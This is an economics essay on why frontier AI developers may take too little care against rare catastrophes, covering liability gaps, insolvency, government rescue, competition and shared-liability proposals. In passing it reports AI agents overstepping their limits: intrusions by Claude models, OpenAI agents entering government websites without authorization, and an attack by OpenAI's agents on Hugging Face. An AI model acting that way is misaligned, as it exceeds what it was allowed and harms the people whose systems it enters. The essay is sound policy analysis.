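Makarov and Plantin (2015), in *Rewarding Trading Skills without Inducing Gambling*, are more optimistic about contracts. In their model, long-term contracts that adjust payment dates in response to a manager's cumulative performance can deter the manager from hiding tail risk. Managers in the model are more likely to hide this risk when they are impatient and can apply their skills on a larger scale.

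A developer that skips the $1 billion safety measure makes much the same trade as the unskilled manager, saving $1 billion a year in exchange for a small extra chance of disaster. It is even harder to catch, because its extra risk is half a percentage point a year rather than nine. The developer doesn't have to be dishonest to do this. Foster and Young note that managers who sincerely overestimate their ability are as dangerous to investors as frauds.

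The analogy between fund managers and AI developers has limits. A fund manager can use options to manufacture almost any return, but a developer that skips precautions gains only the money it saves and whatever it earns by releasing models sooner. It still has to build a model that customers want. The argument about deposits also does not apply well to liability. A deposit is expensive for a skilled manager because it ties up money for years, but a developer pays damages only after a disaster. Liability can therefore deter careless developers without driving out careful ones, at least up to the amount a developer can pay.

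### Small probabilities in practice

The investor in these calculations knows the two possible risks and reasons correctly. Real people often don't try to work out the risk. Kunreuther and Pauly (2004), in *Neglecting Disaster*, argue that this can be sensible, because finding out the true probability of a rare event takes effort. A homeowner with a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of losing $200,000 loses $20 a year on average, which doesn't justify much research. Below some threshold, people stop looking for the probability and act as if it were zero.

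Experiments suggest that many people can't use such probabilities even when they have them. *Ignoring Disaster* (Kunreuther and Pauly, 2001) describes a study in which participants rated a fictional chemical plant near a city about equally safe whether the chance of death was 1 in 100,000 or 1 in 10 million. *Protecting Against Low-Probability Disasters* (Schade, Kunreuther and Koellinger, 2012) found that when people had only vague information about a risk, making it 1,000 times larger had almost no effect on what they would pay for insurance. How much they worried mattered far more than how likely they thought the loss was.

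But not everyone treats a small risk as zero. In *Insurance for Low-Probability Hazards* (McClelland, Schulze and Coursey, 1993), participants bid real money for insurance against losing $4. Average bids were close to the expected loss at most probabilities. At 1%, the developer's risk in the running example, some participants bid nothing and others far more than the expected loss. If customers for AI split the same way, a careless developer can still sell to those who see no risk.

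The most encouraging experiment for market discipline is in *Insurance Decision-Making For Rare Events*, where 63% of participants chose insurance in a way consistent with weighing costs and probabilities correctly. However, they knew the exact probability and cost of a hurricane and knew that neither would change, whereas nobody has that information about AI disasters.

Floods are a useful test outside the laboratory because US homeowners can look up their risk on public maps and the price of federal flood insurance barely changes after a flood. Gallagher (2013), in *Learning about an Infrequent Event*, found that the number of policies in flooded communities rose by 9% after a flood, then declined until the effect was undetectable after nine years. Some of the decline may be due to people moving away. Policies also increased, by about a third as much, in communities that had stayed dry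 but shared a television market with a flooded area. The increase was just as large when the flooded area had a different flood history, which suggests that people were responding to the news coverage rather than to what the flood implied about their own risk.

Professionals make similar mistakes. *Neglected Risks, Financial Innovation, and Financial Fragility* (Gennaioli, Shleifer and Vishny, 2012) models a market in which investors want safe assets and overlook certain unlikely risks. Banks then create securities that look safe but aren't, and sell far too many of them. A small piece of news can remind investors of the overlooked risk, and they then all try to sell. In the 2000s, investors and banks treated top-rated securities made from US mortgages as close substitutes for government bonds. They knew house prices could fall, but they didn't expect prices to fall so fast or the securities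 to be so sensitive to the fall.

In this kind of market, discipline is too weak for years and then tightens suddenly, after firms have already taken the risk. A long quiet period makes this problem worse. *Neglected Risks*, a later paper by Gennaioli and colleagues, models investors who overreact to a run of good news because such a run is what they would expect from a safe asset. In the running example, ten clean years should raise an investor's confidence from 50% to 51%, but investors like these would become far more confident.

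Trout cites research showing that managers have the same biases, although older firms in industries that have already had disasters tend to handle tail risks better. Managers also hold their jobs for only a few years. A chief executive who leaves after five years has a 95% chance of leaving before any disaster if they skip the safety measure, and a 97.5% chance if they adopt it.

Describing the risk over a longer period may help. Kunreuther and Pauly suggest telling homeowners that they have a better than 1 in 5 chance of a flood over 25 years, instead of a 1% chance each year. In *Broad Bracketing for Low Probability Events* (2020), Chaudhry, Hand and Kunreuther tested this kind of description and found that its effect did not shrink when people decided repeatedly and saw the results. But calculating the risk over a longer period requires a credible yearly figure.

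### Near misses, tests and audits

Observers can judge the risk of a disaster sooner if they can see the smaller failures that tend to come before one. If developers have 100 near misses for every disaster, three years without a near miss are as informative as 300 years without a disaster. The four intrusions by Claude models that Anthropic reported might count as near misses.

Near misses indicate the risk of disaster only if they have the same causes as disasters. A developer could eliminate most of its near misses by fixing one common, harmless fault and leave the risk of disaster unchanged. Developers also have to look for near misses and report them honestly. A developer that searches thoroughly will find more, so customers who simply punish high counts will discourage developers from looking. Managers then have to act on the reports. Trout cites a study by Andrew Hopkins of why BP ignored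 near misses at its Texas City refinery, where an explosion killed 15 workers in 2005.

An investor can learn as much from one good test as from centuries of clean operation. Suppose that 90% of developers with the safety measure would pass a test, but only 30% of those without it. An investor who was 50% confident that a developer had the measure would be 75% confident after a single pass, the same increase that 218 clean years would produce. If developers without the measure learn to prepare for the test and 80% of them pass, a pass raises the investor's confidence only to 53%. Developers' published test results are therefore most useful when somebody else chose the tests and the developer couldn't train its models to pass them.

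An auditor can check directly whether the developer has adopted the measure, which is close to the openness about strategy that Foster and Young want from fund managers. But an audit can't establish how much the measure reduces the risk. For that, engineers, regulators or insurers have to analyze how a disaster could happen. Outsiders also have to see the results of that analysis, and investors and airlines didn't see them after the first 737 MAX crash.

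Even occasional audits can change a developer's incentives. Skipping the safety measure saves the developer $1 billion a year and adds an expected $200 million to its own losses from a disaster, for a net gain of $800 million. If customers would withdraw $10 billion of business on finding out, skipping the measure would be unprofitable whenever the yearly chance of discovery was above 8%. But customers would have to care that much about a danger that mostly threatens other people.

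## Harm to outsiders and losses larger than the firm

Most victims in the running example are not customers who could take their business elsewhere, so their losses affect the developer only if they can sue it or persuade a government to punish it. Governments can hurt a firm, as US regulators hurt Boeing by grounding the 737 MAX. Courts try to match damages to the harm, but a political penalty depends on public anger and on how badly the country needs the product, so it may be far larger or smaller than the harm.

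### Gaps in US tort law

Tort law lets people sue for harm even when they have no contract with whoever caused it. Victims usually have to prove that the defendant's wrongdoing more likely than not caused the harm. When many AI systems from different companies interact, it is hard to trace harm to any one developer, so Trout expects developers to escape liability for various harms of this kind unless the law changes.

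Victims can fail to prove causation even when it is clear whose model caused the harm. Suppose they sue the developer in the running example for negligently skipping the safety measure. The measure would have cut the chance of disaster from 1% to 0.5%, so there is a 50% chance that it would have prevented this one. The victims must show that it more likely than not would have done so, which means a probability above 50%, so they lose on the statistics alone. An investigation might reveal what went wrong and allow them to win. But a developer that expected courts to rely on the statistics would expect to pay nothing for skipping a measure worth $2 billion a year to society.

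If a criminal uses a model to help build a weapon that kills people, the developer can argue that the criminal caused the deaths. US courts sometimes hold that a deliberate crime breaks the causal link between another party's carelessness and the harm, especially if the crime was hard to foresee. Frontier developers may struggle to argue that such crimes were unforeseeable, because they publish assessments of this risk.

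US courts also generally reject claims against strangers for pure economic loss, which is lost money without injury to the claimant's body or property. In *Robins Dry Dock v. Flint* (1927), a dry dock damaged a ship's propeller, and the US Supreme Court refused to compensate a business that had hired the ship and could not use it during the repairs. An AI system that shut down payment networks for a week could cost shops and factories billions of dollars without damaging anything they own. Congress can make exceptions, as it did in the Oil Pollution Act of 1990, which lets fishermen and hotels claim lost profits after a spill. That helps explain why BP's bill was so large.

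Gaps like these affect a developer's incentives just as a cap on damages would. If victims could recover only $100 billion of the $400 billion, the safety measure would save the developer an average of $500 million a year in damages, however rich the developer was.

### The judgment-proof problem

If the law makes the developer liable for the full $400 billion but the developer is worth only $100 billion, it will treat the liability as $100 billion, because it can't lose more than it has. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) analyzes this behavior. The developer will spend at most $500 million a year on the safety measure (0.5% of $100 billion), although the measure is worth $2 billion a year to society.

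Shareholders can't lose more than their shares are worth, so a disaster costs them the same whether it does $100 billion of harm or $4 trillion. They gain nothing from a precaution that makes the disaster smaller but still large enough to bankrupt the firm. For example, a faster way to shut down a runaway model might cut the harm from $400 billion to $200 billion. If the chance of disaster is 1% a year, that would be worth $2 billion a year to society and nothing to the shareholders.

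A judgment-proof firm may also take on projects that cost society more than they are worth. Shavell gives the example of an electric utility with $100 million in assets that builds a nuclear plant capable of causing billions of dollars in losses. The $100 billion developer expects to lose an average of $1 billion a year to disasters that cost society an average of $4 billion a year. It will go ahead with a project that earns $2 billion a year before accident costs, although the project leaves society $2 billion a year worse off.

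The developer also has little reason to buy insurance voluntarily, because three-quarters of the $4 billion yearly premium for full cover would pay for harm beyond what the developer could pay without insurance.

The problem is less severe under negligence. If courts treated the safety measure as part of proper care, adopting it would eliminate the developer's expected payments, whereas under strict liability it only halves them. The developer would then spend up to $1 billion a year on the measure (1% of $100 billion), twice as much as under strict liability. This works only if courts know about the measure and victims can prove that its absence contributed to the harm.

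Shavell also considers criminal penalties, since the threat of prison can deter managers even when their firm has too little money to lose. But they are costly to impose.

Beard (1990), in *Bankruptcy and Care Choice*, showed that a firm facing possible bankruptcy may take too much care as well as too little. Care costs such a firm less than it appears to, because if an accident bankrupts the firm, the money it spent on care would have gone to the victims anyway. For example, a developer worth $100 billion might have a 50% chance of causing a $120 billion disaster. Halving that chance would reduce expected harm by $30 billion, so society should spend up to that amount to do it. The developer would spend up to $33.3 billion, because a 75% chance of keeping the remaining $66.7 billion has the same expected value as a 50% chance of keeping $100 billion.

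This effect almost vanishes when disasters are rare, as Trout points out, following Shavell. In the running example, it raises the most that the developer would spend from $500 million to about $502.5 million a year. *When Will Judgment Proof Injurers Take Too Much Precaution?* finds that precautions that only make the harm smaller can't lead to excessive care. Van ’t Veld, Rausser and Simon (1997), in *The Judgment Proof Opportunity*, doubt that even precautions that make accidents less likely lead to it, at least in firms without debt. They argue that owners would pay out spare cash as dividends rather than leave it in the firm for victims to take, so a dollar spent on care would cost the owners a full dollar.

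### Moving dangerous work into small companies

Firms can also arrange their affairs so that they won't be able to pay. Van ’t Veld and colleagues describe how businesses responded when the Oil Pollution Act of 1990 effectively removed the limits on liability for oil spills. A Texas trader offered to own refiners' oil and bear the liability until the oil reached them, for at least 10 cents a barrel. Some shipowners prepared to split their fleets into companies that each owned a single ship. Such companies owned 29.6% of the ocean-going tankers trading in the US in 1980 and 45.5% in 1991. The Act came near the end of that period, so much of the increase may have had other causes.

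Ringleb and Wiggins (1990), in *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-Term Hazards*, studied hazardous work that makes people ill long after exposure. The delay gives a company years to move the work into a separate small firm that will have little money when the victims sue. They examined how many small firms entered the US economy between 1967 and 1980, and linked changes in liability rules to substantial changes in the rate of small-firm entry into risky industries.

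Other studies suggest that firms don't always respond this way. *Liability and organizational choice* found that oil companies contracted out less after the 1989 *Exxon Valdez* spill increased their liability. A contractor with little to lose may be careless, and the company that hired it may have to pay for some of the accidents. *Accidents Waiting to Happen* compared US states with different liability rules for hazardous waste. It found that strict liability reduced the number and severity of toxic releases, after accounting for the possibility that severe releases had influenced which rule a state chose. Small firms may have specialized in riskier processes because they were partly sheltered from liability, but they hadn't necessarily become more numerous.

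More direct evidence comes from a US Supreme Court decision that gave some parent companies stronger protection from their subsidiaries' cleanup costs. Akey and Appel, in *The Limits of Limited Liability*, found that these subsidiaries then emitted 5–9% more toxic pollution, apparently because they invested less in controlling it, not because they produced more. Because the change came from a court, the result is unlikely to reflect careless companies choosing to set up subsidiaries. The increase is modest, but the subsidiaries still had to obey pollution rules and were still liable up to the value of their own assets. Judson Boomhower's study of oil producers also found evidence of a judgment-proof effect.

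A frontier developer could try something similar by running its most dangerous tests in a subsidiary, or by licensing a model to a small company that deals with the public. The developer would find it harder to separate itself from the model, since the model is its most valuable asset. Courts can also sometimes hold a parent company liable for a subsidiary. Shavell notes that extending liability this way reduces risk if the parent has money at stake and can control the subsidiary's actions.

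### Expected rescue by the state

A firm has less to fear from a disaster if it expects the government to step in. Economists call the resulting carelessness charity hazard. Trout argues that governments can't credibly promise to abandon the victims of a major disaster or let a vital industry collapse, and often fail to charge for this protection. For frontier AI, Trout thinks the possible disasters are certainly large enough to force an emergency response, and that governments increasingly see the industry as too important to lose.

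An expected rescue weakens a developer's incentive to be careful more if it protects the shareholders. If the owners of the $100 billion developer expected to keep $40 billion after a disaster, they would have only $60 billion to lose, and the safety measure would be worth $300 million a year to them instead of $500 million. But a government can save a company without saving its shareholders. When the US government rescued the insurer AIG in 2008, it took a stake of almost 80%. A government that needed an AI developer's models could take over the company or arrange its sale to a rival.

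A rescue on those terms still weakens pressure from lenders, because lenders who expect the government to repay them have little reason to charge a reckless developer higher interest.

Government relief for victims weakens a firm's incentive to prevent harm only if it reduces what the firm has to pay. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, Congress set up a compensation fund, and families who accepted its payments gave up their right to sue the airlines. A government could instead pay victims quickly and then recover the money from the developer, which would largely preserve the developer's incentive as long as the developer could pay.

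### Could frontier developers pay?

Trout asked in December 2025 whether the leading AI companies could survive an unexpected liability of $20 billion, which is roughly as much insurance as any single company can buy. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon clearly could, since each had net assets and annual revenue in the hundreds of billions of dollars. Smaller start-ups such as Mistral and Cohere probably couldn't. OpenAI and Anthropic were losing money at the time, so their survival would have depended on whether investors would give them more money just after a disaster.

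Trout concluded, with some surprise, that insolvency isn't the main reason to expect frontier developers to take too little care. The legal scholar Gabriel Weil treats insolvency as the main problem, as Trout had in earlier work. Trout now doubts that Sam Altman of OpenAI or Elon Musk of xAI would act much differently if the law required their companies to hold $20 billion in cash.

Twenty billion dollars is a sensible figure for asking what insurance could add, but it is only a twentieth of the loss in the running example. Trout (2026) accepts in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* that a large enough catastrophe would leave AI companies unable to pay, and that victims or taxpayers would bear the rest of the loss.

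Anthropic has become much richer since Trout's test. The blog thezvi, citing the company's share prospectus, reports that it had $112.4 billion in cash and $19.3 billion in short-term investments on June 30, 2026. That was more than enough to pay $20 billion six times, but only about a third of a $400 billion liability. In November the company went public in an offering of about $81 billion, according to the Associated Press story *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever*. If Anthropic received all of that and still had its June balance, it would have about $213 billion, a little over half of the $400 billion.

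Victims would also have to compete with other creditors. Anthropic is due to pay about $450 billion for cloud computing over the next seven to ten years, mostly under contracts it can't cancel, according to Wall Street Journal reporting quoted by thezvi. The blog itself estimates the company's computing commitments at roughly $800 billion. Suppose Anthropic went bankrupt with $213 billion in cash and no other valuable assets, and the cloud providers claimed the full $450 billion alongside the victims' $400 billion. If all creditors ranked equally, each would receive about 25 cents on the dollar, and the victims would get about $100 billion in total. But the providers could rent their computers to other customers, which should reduce their claims and leave more for the victims.

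The Associated Press put Anthropic's market value at roughly $1.75 trillion at the end of its first day of trading, more than four times the $400 billion in damages. A company can turn market value into cash by selling new shares, but only at the price investors will pay after the disaster. If investors thought Anthropic was worth $600 billion before paying damages, it could raise the whole $400 billion by giving new investors two-thirds of the company. At $300 billion, it couldn't raise enough. A disaster that frightened customers and regulators away from AI would also hurt other AI companies, so some of the most likely investors would be short of money.

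Owners' incentive to prevent a disaster depends on everything they would lose, including market value that never reaches the victims. If a disaster destroyed Anthropic, its shareholders would lose $1.75 trillion. Halving a 1% annual chance of that would be worth $8.75 billion a year to them, more than four times its value to society. On these figures, a lack of assets could explain why a developer as valuable as Anthropic would neglect a disaster costing several trillion dollars, but not one costing $400 billion. Many victims of the $400 billion disaster might still go unpaid.

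But the owners lose everything only if the disaster destroys the company. If most victims have no valid claim and most customers stay, the developer may lose only $40 billion, and the safety measure is again worth just $200 million a year to it. For the richest developers, gaps in liability are therefore a bigger problem than insolvency, at least for disasters on the scale of the running example.

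OpenAI looked more vulnerable in the figures Trout collected in mid-2025. Investors had valued it at $300 billion that March, and its own projections implied it might lose $14 billion in 2026. At that valuation, its owners would have spent at most $1.5 billion a year on the safety measure, even if they expected a disaster to wipe them out. Those figures are too old to show what OpenAI could pay in late 2026, which would depend on its current cash, its debts and computing commitments, and what investors would pay for its shares after a disaster.

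### The survival motive

The owners of a bankrupt firm lose its future profits as well as its current assets, so they have a reason to keep it solvent. Mary Evans and Scott Gilpatric model this motive in *Abatement, Care, and Compliance by Firms in Financial Distress* (2017), which Trout discusses in detail. In the model, a firm can go bankrupt because of an accident or because its ordinary business does badly. Spending on care reduces the risk of bankruptcy from an accident but increases the risk from ordinary business, since it uses up money the firm may need in a bad year.

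When accidents are the greater threat to a firm's survival, its motive to survive can lead it to take more care than is best for society. A developer might be worth $100 billion, mostly because of its expected future profits, but have only $30 billion in cash and be unable to raise more. A disaster that did $40 billion of harm would bankrupt it and cost its owners $100 billion. They would spend up to $500 million a year to halve a 1% annual chance of that disaster, although the reduction would be worth only $200 million a year to society.

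When weak profits are the greater threat, the firm takes even less care than the ordinary judgment-proof argument predicts. Suppose spending $1 billion a year on safety would raise the same developer's yearly chance of running out of money by one percentage point. The owners would face an expected loss of $1 billion a year on top of the $1 billion spent, for a benefit of $500 million.

Studies of pollution support the idea that firms short of money take less care. Cohn and Deryugina (2018), in *Firm-Level Financial Resources and Environmental Spills*, found that US firms had more spills when their cash flow was low in the same year or earlier. Spills were not related to later cash flow, so it is less likely that they caused the shortage of money. Ohlrogge (2023), in *Down the Tubes*, followed about 350 US firms that eventually went bankrupt. Their rate of releasing pollutants beyond legal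 limits rose by 50% as bankruptcy approached, then returned to its earlier level once they had filed. Firms near bankruptcy have little cash and little left to lose, and the increase alone doesn't show which of these made them careless.

For frontier developers, Trout thinks the threat from competitors outweighs the threat from rare liabilities, so the survival motive probably reduces care. This fits a start-up that needs a successful model to raise its next funding round better than it fits Anthropic in late 2026. Anthropic's $450 billion in cloud contracts averages $45–64 billion a year, not far below its revenue of $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or $67 billion a year at that rate. But it had more than $130 billion in cash and short-term investments in June, and thezvi puts its cash flow for the first half of the year at $3.9 billion. Spending $1 billion a year on safety would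 barely affect its chance of bankruptcy. A precaution that kept its best model off the market for several months could be a much greater threat, because the company would still owe its cloud bills while customers tried a competitor's model.

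## Competition between developers and their shared reputation

The safety measure in the running example costs the developer money but doesn't affect its sales. A precaution that delays a new model also gives rivals time to take the developer's customers. The prospect of losing them can lead a developer to refuse a worthwhile precaution, even if it would have to pay for all the harm it caused.

### The cost of waiting

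Suppose a developer's business is worth $1 trillion. Several months of extra testing before each year's main release would halve the 1% yearly chance of a $400 billion disaster, but would cost the developer 0.5% of its business, or $5 billion. Rivals would gain most of that as customers switched to their similar models. If rivals gain $4.5 billion, the delay costs society only $500 million and reduces expected damage by $2 billion.

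The developer will still refuse to wait. Even if it had to pay the full $400 billion after a disaster, halving the risk would save it $2 billion a year, less than half the cost of the delay. It would break even only if a disaster wiped out its entire $1 trillion business.

If every developer waited, none would lose customers to a rival that didn't. The table shows what a developer gains or loses each year, in billions of dollars, compared with a year in which nobody waits. The figures are for a developer with one equal rival, where each would pay in full for a disaster it caused.

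| | Rival waits | Rival releases at once |
|---|---|---|
| **Developer waits** | +1.5 | −3 |
| **Developer releases at once** | +4.5 | 0 |

The developer is better off releasing at once whatever the rival does, and the rival faces the same choice. In this prisoner's dilemma, neither waits, although both would be $1.5 billion better off if both did.

An agreement to wait would solve the problem only if developers had enough to lose from a disaster. A developer that expects to lose $40 billion in a disaster values the lower risk at $200 million a year, so waiting would leave it worse off even if its rival waited too. On these numbers, only developers that expect to lose more than $100 billion would benefit from an agreement.

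Friedman (2025), in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, sees the same dilemma in remarks by Elon Musk, who said he held back on AI and humanoid robots until he realized others would build them anyway. When only one developer waits, the delay can also backfire if its rival is less careful. If gaining the developer's customers led the rival to raise its own yearly chance of disaster from 1% to 1.5%, the delay would achieve nothing.

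Some evidence suggests that the race reduces care. Trout cites reports that leading developers rushed their tests for dangerous capabilities or ran them only after releasing the model. Trout also cites a survey in which 70% of machine-learning experts wanted safety research to have a higher priority. This fits the theory, but overconfident managers might have neglected safety even without rivals. Boeing's 737 MAX is a clearer example. According to Homeland Security News Wire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research*, pressure to catch up with Airbus led Boeing to hide the plane's limitations.

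### When rivals compete on safety

Mark Zuckerberg of Meta holds that developers already have strong incentives to move at a safe pace without coordinating, as Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026) reports. His argument is a good one for failures that customers notice. A model that invents facts is hard to sell to a bank, so the developer that fixes the problem first gains an advantage. Trout's review of the economic literature even finds that firms selling close substitutes may spend too much on safety, because each hopes to take the other's customers.

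The same literature finds that competition makes reputation a weaker substitute for information. This fits Klein and Leffler's model, since competition leaves a firm with less future profit to lose by damaging its reputation. Competition therefore helps most when customers can judge safety for themselves, but they can't judge the risk of a disaster that has never happened.

Staff may be better judges than customers. Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that he asked new recruits to tell the companies they had turned down which responsible practice attracted them to Anthropic. He says that after a few recruits did so, the other companies nearly always became much more interested in the practice. He calls this a "Race to the Top" and thinks it is a powerful counterweight to commercial pressure. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing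 the Frontier Essay*, likes the mechanism but worries that recruits may praise a practice just to fit in at Anthropic, which would mislead its rivals about what recruits want.

Investors may reward safety too. An analyst quoted in TheWrap's *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI* said Anthropic was asking public investors to pay for its credibility on safety. But recruits and investors can reward only what they hear about. They might notice a developer's published risk report but are unlikely to know whether the developer spent an extra month testing a model.

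Fladgate reports that OpenAI cancelled its latest model in September 2026 over safety concerns, despite intense competition. By then OpenAI had disclosed several incidents in which its agents entered government websites without authorization, so the public and the government were already watching. The cancellation is good evidence that a developer will accept a costly delay once its failures have become visible, but weaker evidence that it would do so for dangers that have not yet caused any incidents.

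### Research that rivals can copy

Some precautions require research, which costs the same however many customers the developer has. When more competitors share the market, each sells less and earns a smaller return on that research. The evidence is mixed. Trout cites a study that found more investment in pollution control in industries with fewer, larger firms, but later work contradicted it.

Funding research is harder still if rivals can copy the results. Suppose the $1 billion safety measure is a yearly research program whose findings all six developers can use. Each would gain $200 million a year from halving its own risk, so none would fund the program alone. Together they would gain $1.2 billion a year, and they could pay for the program by contributing about $167 million each. Society would gain $12 billion a year if each developer had been running a separate 1% risk.

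Friedman expects this problem to affect tools for detecting and constraining dangerous AI behavior, since competitors may easily copy or reverse-engineer them. Copying also removes the advantage a developer would have gained from a safer product. But once somebody has paid for the research, society should want it copied as widely as possible. Amodei's Race to the Top partly relies on such copying, because Anthropic publishes safety methods for other companies to adopt.

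Sharing some safety information with rivals can be risky. When METR reported on the pace of Anthropic's research, Anthropic redacted much of the report. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said in a statement carried by the Indian news outlet ETV Bharat that the details were commercially sensitive and might show other developers how to go faster.

Companies outside the competition can sometimes pay for safety research. US car insurers jointly fund an institute that develops safety technology and rates cars for crashworthiness. The insurers save money on claims when any manufacturer's cars become safer.

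### One developer's disaster

A disaster at one developer could help its rivals if its customers switched to them. It could also hurt them if frightened customers and governments turned against AI in general. Trout expects the second effect to be important for frontier AI, because outsiders find it easier to judge an industry than each company's precautions.

Suppose a disaster costs the developer responsible $40 billion and each of its five rivals $20 billion in lost business. A safety measure that cuts one developer's annual risk of causing such a disaster by half a percentage point saves the industry an expected $700 million a year, but that developer counts only its own $200 million. Each developer is therefore tempted to save money and rely on the others' caution. Their shared reputation gives them a reason to police each other, but even if all six acted as one company, they would spend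 no more than $700 million a year on a measure worth $2 billion a year to society, because the rest of the benefit goes to people outside the industry.

The danger remains even if every developer has good intentions. Trout applies an idea called the unilateralist's curse, in which one mistaken actor can do harm that all the others would have avoided. If each developer has a 5% chance of wrongly judging a dangerous model to be safe, there is a 26% chance that at least one of six developers judging independently will release it.

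### What the nuclear industry did after Three Mile Island

In March 1979 a reactor at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The public and regulators turned against the whole US nuclear industry, not just the plant's owner, and Trout cites evidence that the reaction reduced profits and slowed expansion. Other operators realized that their future depended on the worst-run plant in the country, and the political scientist Joseph Rees called his history of the period *Hostages of Each Other*.

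US nuclear plant operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, after the Three Mile Island accident. INPO inspects plants, collects good practices, carries out research and gives operators report cards with recommendations. At first it relied mainly on peer pressure. An executive whose plant performed badly had to face the heads of other companies, who knew that an accident there would hurt their companies too.

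The industry later attached financial consequences to INPO's inspections through Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), a mutual insurer. An operator must belong to INPO to buy a NEIL policy, and NEIL uses the inspections to decide whom to insure and how much to charge. Running a plant badly can therefore raise its owner's annual premiums even if no accident occurs.

INPO also depended on the government's power to punish operators that ignored it, since the Nuclear Regulatory Commission could revoke a plant's license. In one case Trout describes, INPO got a plant owner's chief executive and chief operating officer dismissed by leaking damaging information to the Commission. Scholars of the industry argue that the continuing threat of stricter regulation was crucial to keeping self-policing effective.

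Trout regards this as an unusually successful case of self-regulation. But government regulation tightened over the same period, so it is hard to know how much of the improvement came from INPO. A shared reputation also did not always make the industry more open. When the owner of Three Mile Island sued the reactor's manufacturer, embarrassing evidence about both companies began to emerge. The companies suddenly settled after other plant owners pressed them to.

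The insurer's role is also uncertain. American Nuclear Insurers, a pool of conventional insurers, already covered operators' liability before the accident and made some effort to monitor them. Trout takes this as a sign that mutual insurers are better at making an industry cooperate. The comparison is rough, since NEIL, a mutual, covers the operators' own property and lost power rather than harm to outsiders, and it began work just after the accident had frightened every operator.

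AI developers would find it harder to set up a body like INPO. Most US electric utilities in 1979 were regional monopolies, so an operator could share a safety method or shut a reactor for repairs without losing customers to another member. AI developers compete for the same customers, and their technology changes much faster than nuclear technology.

### Making rivals pay for each other's disasters

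Friedman proposes a rule he calls shared residual liability, meant to give developers a reason to police each other before a disaster. If one developer caused a catastrophe and couldn't pay all the damages, the others would have to pay the rest. Each developer's share would depend on its riskiness, estimated from figures such as its computing power, the size of its models and its AI revenue. He bases the idea on US state guaranty funds, through which insurance companies cover the debts of insurers that fail.

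Suppose six equally risky developers are each worth $100 billion, and one causes the $400 billion disaster. It pays $100 billion and goes bankrupt, and the other five pay $60 billion each. Before the disaster, each of those five would gain an average of $300 million a year if the developer adopted the safety measure. Their combined gain of $1.5 billion and the developer's own $500 million add up to the measure's full $2 billion value to society. If the six could bargain easily, they would make sure the developer adopted it.

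The bargaining is the difficult part. The developer itself still gains only $500 million from a measure costing $1 billion, so its rivals have to pressure it or contribute to the cost, and each rival would prefer that the others do so. They also have to verify that the developer has adopted the measure, and it may not want competitors inspecting its offices. Friedman suggests safety agreements, third-party audits and an antitrust exemption to make cooperation easier.

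The formula for dividing the bill is another weakness. Friedman intends it to reward safer developers, but it relies on computing power, model size and revenue, which mostly measure a developer's size. A developer that bought the safety measure would still owe just as much when a rival failed, unless the formula also counted precautions.

Moral hazard is less of a problem if rivals pay only after the responsible developer has run out of money, because its owners lose everything first. Friedman considers having rivals pay earlier, since a bankrupt developer's staff and models might end up with a less careful company. Earlier payment would also protect the owners, so he suggests making the developer repay its rivals over time. He also points out that rivals who fear recklessness have more reason to prevent it.

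The proposal also works only if courts hold developers liable, as Friedman acknowledges. If gaps in tort law reduced the victims' claims from $400 billion to $100 billion, the developer could pay them itself and its rivals would owe nothing. Mowshowitz quotes Amodei as wanting responsibility for harm to follow fault, which is hard to reconcile with charging careful developers for a disaster that a careless one caused.

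Trout's objection is based on the history of the nuclear industry. In 1975 Congress made all nuclear operators share the losses from a major accident at any plant, but required them to pay only after one happened. The operators didn't create an effective body to police each other until after Three Mile Island. Trout concludes that shared liability may make firms' common interest more obvious without getting them to act on it, and prefers compulsory insurance with premiums paid in advance.

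This is a serious objection, though it rests on one industry and a gap of only four years. Friedman's counterexample is that large US law firms compete for clients but have formed mutual insurers. However, law firms have much more experience of claims against them than AI developers do. Developers facing a bill that may never arrive are more like the nuclear operators before 1979, so shared liability would probably work better if they owed a payment every year.

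### What developers do together now

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry nonprofit, in 2023. In April 2026 Hindustan Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China* reported that the first three were using the forum to share information about Chinese companies copying their models. They have a safety reason to cooperate, because copies may lack the original's safeguards. But rivals cooperate most easily when it protects their sales, and US officials estimated that copying cost American developers billions of dollars a year in profit.

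A more ambitious body may follow. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic hope to launch a standards body by early 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. The body would set rules for reporting incidents, support outside testing of models before release and decide who is qualified to audit developers, according to Asianet Newsable's *GOOGL, OpenAI, Anthropic Are Reportedly Building Their Own AI Safety Watchdog*. Stan (2026) reports in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that the companies modeled it on FINRA, which regulates US brokers. Unlike FINRA, which answers to a federal regulator, the new body would start without government oversight.

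The White House considered a joint public-private regulator, but the plan stalled after the heads of Meta and Nvidia objected, according to 李 in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*. Meta is not expected to be in the first round of assessments by the safety organization that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are trying to set up, so the organization may have little influence over one of the companies that could damage the industry's reputation.

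The threat of regulation has since grown. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three bills in Congress that would create a regulator with the power to block dangerous models. If developers think one of these bills might pass, they have a reason to make their own industry body effective, much as nuclear operators did.

Developers have also discussed slowing down together. In September 2026, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* proposed common safety standards and limits on the pace of development. Amodei was responding partly to an attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and urged every developer to act as if the incident had been its own. Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Musk endorsed his call. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Anthropic also committed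 to giving outside evaluators the same kind of access as its employees, and that Altman said OpenAI would do the same. These evaluators could help developers check that their rivals were keeping an agreement.

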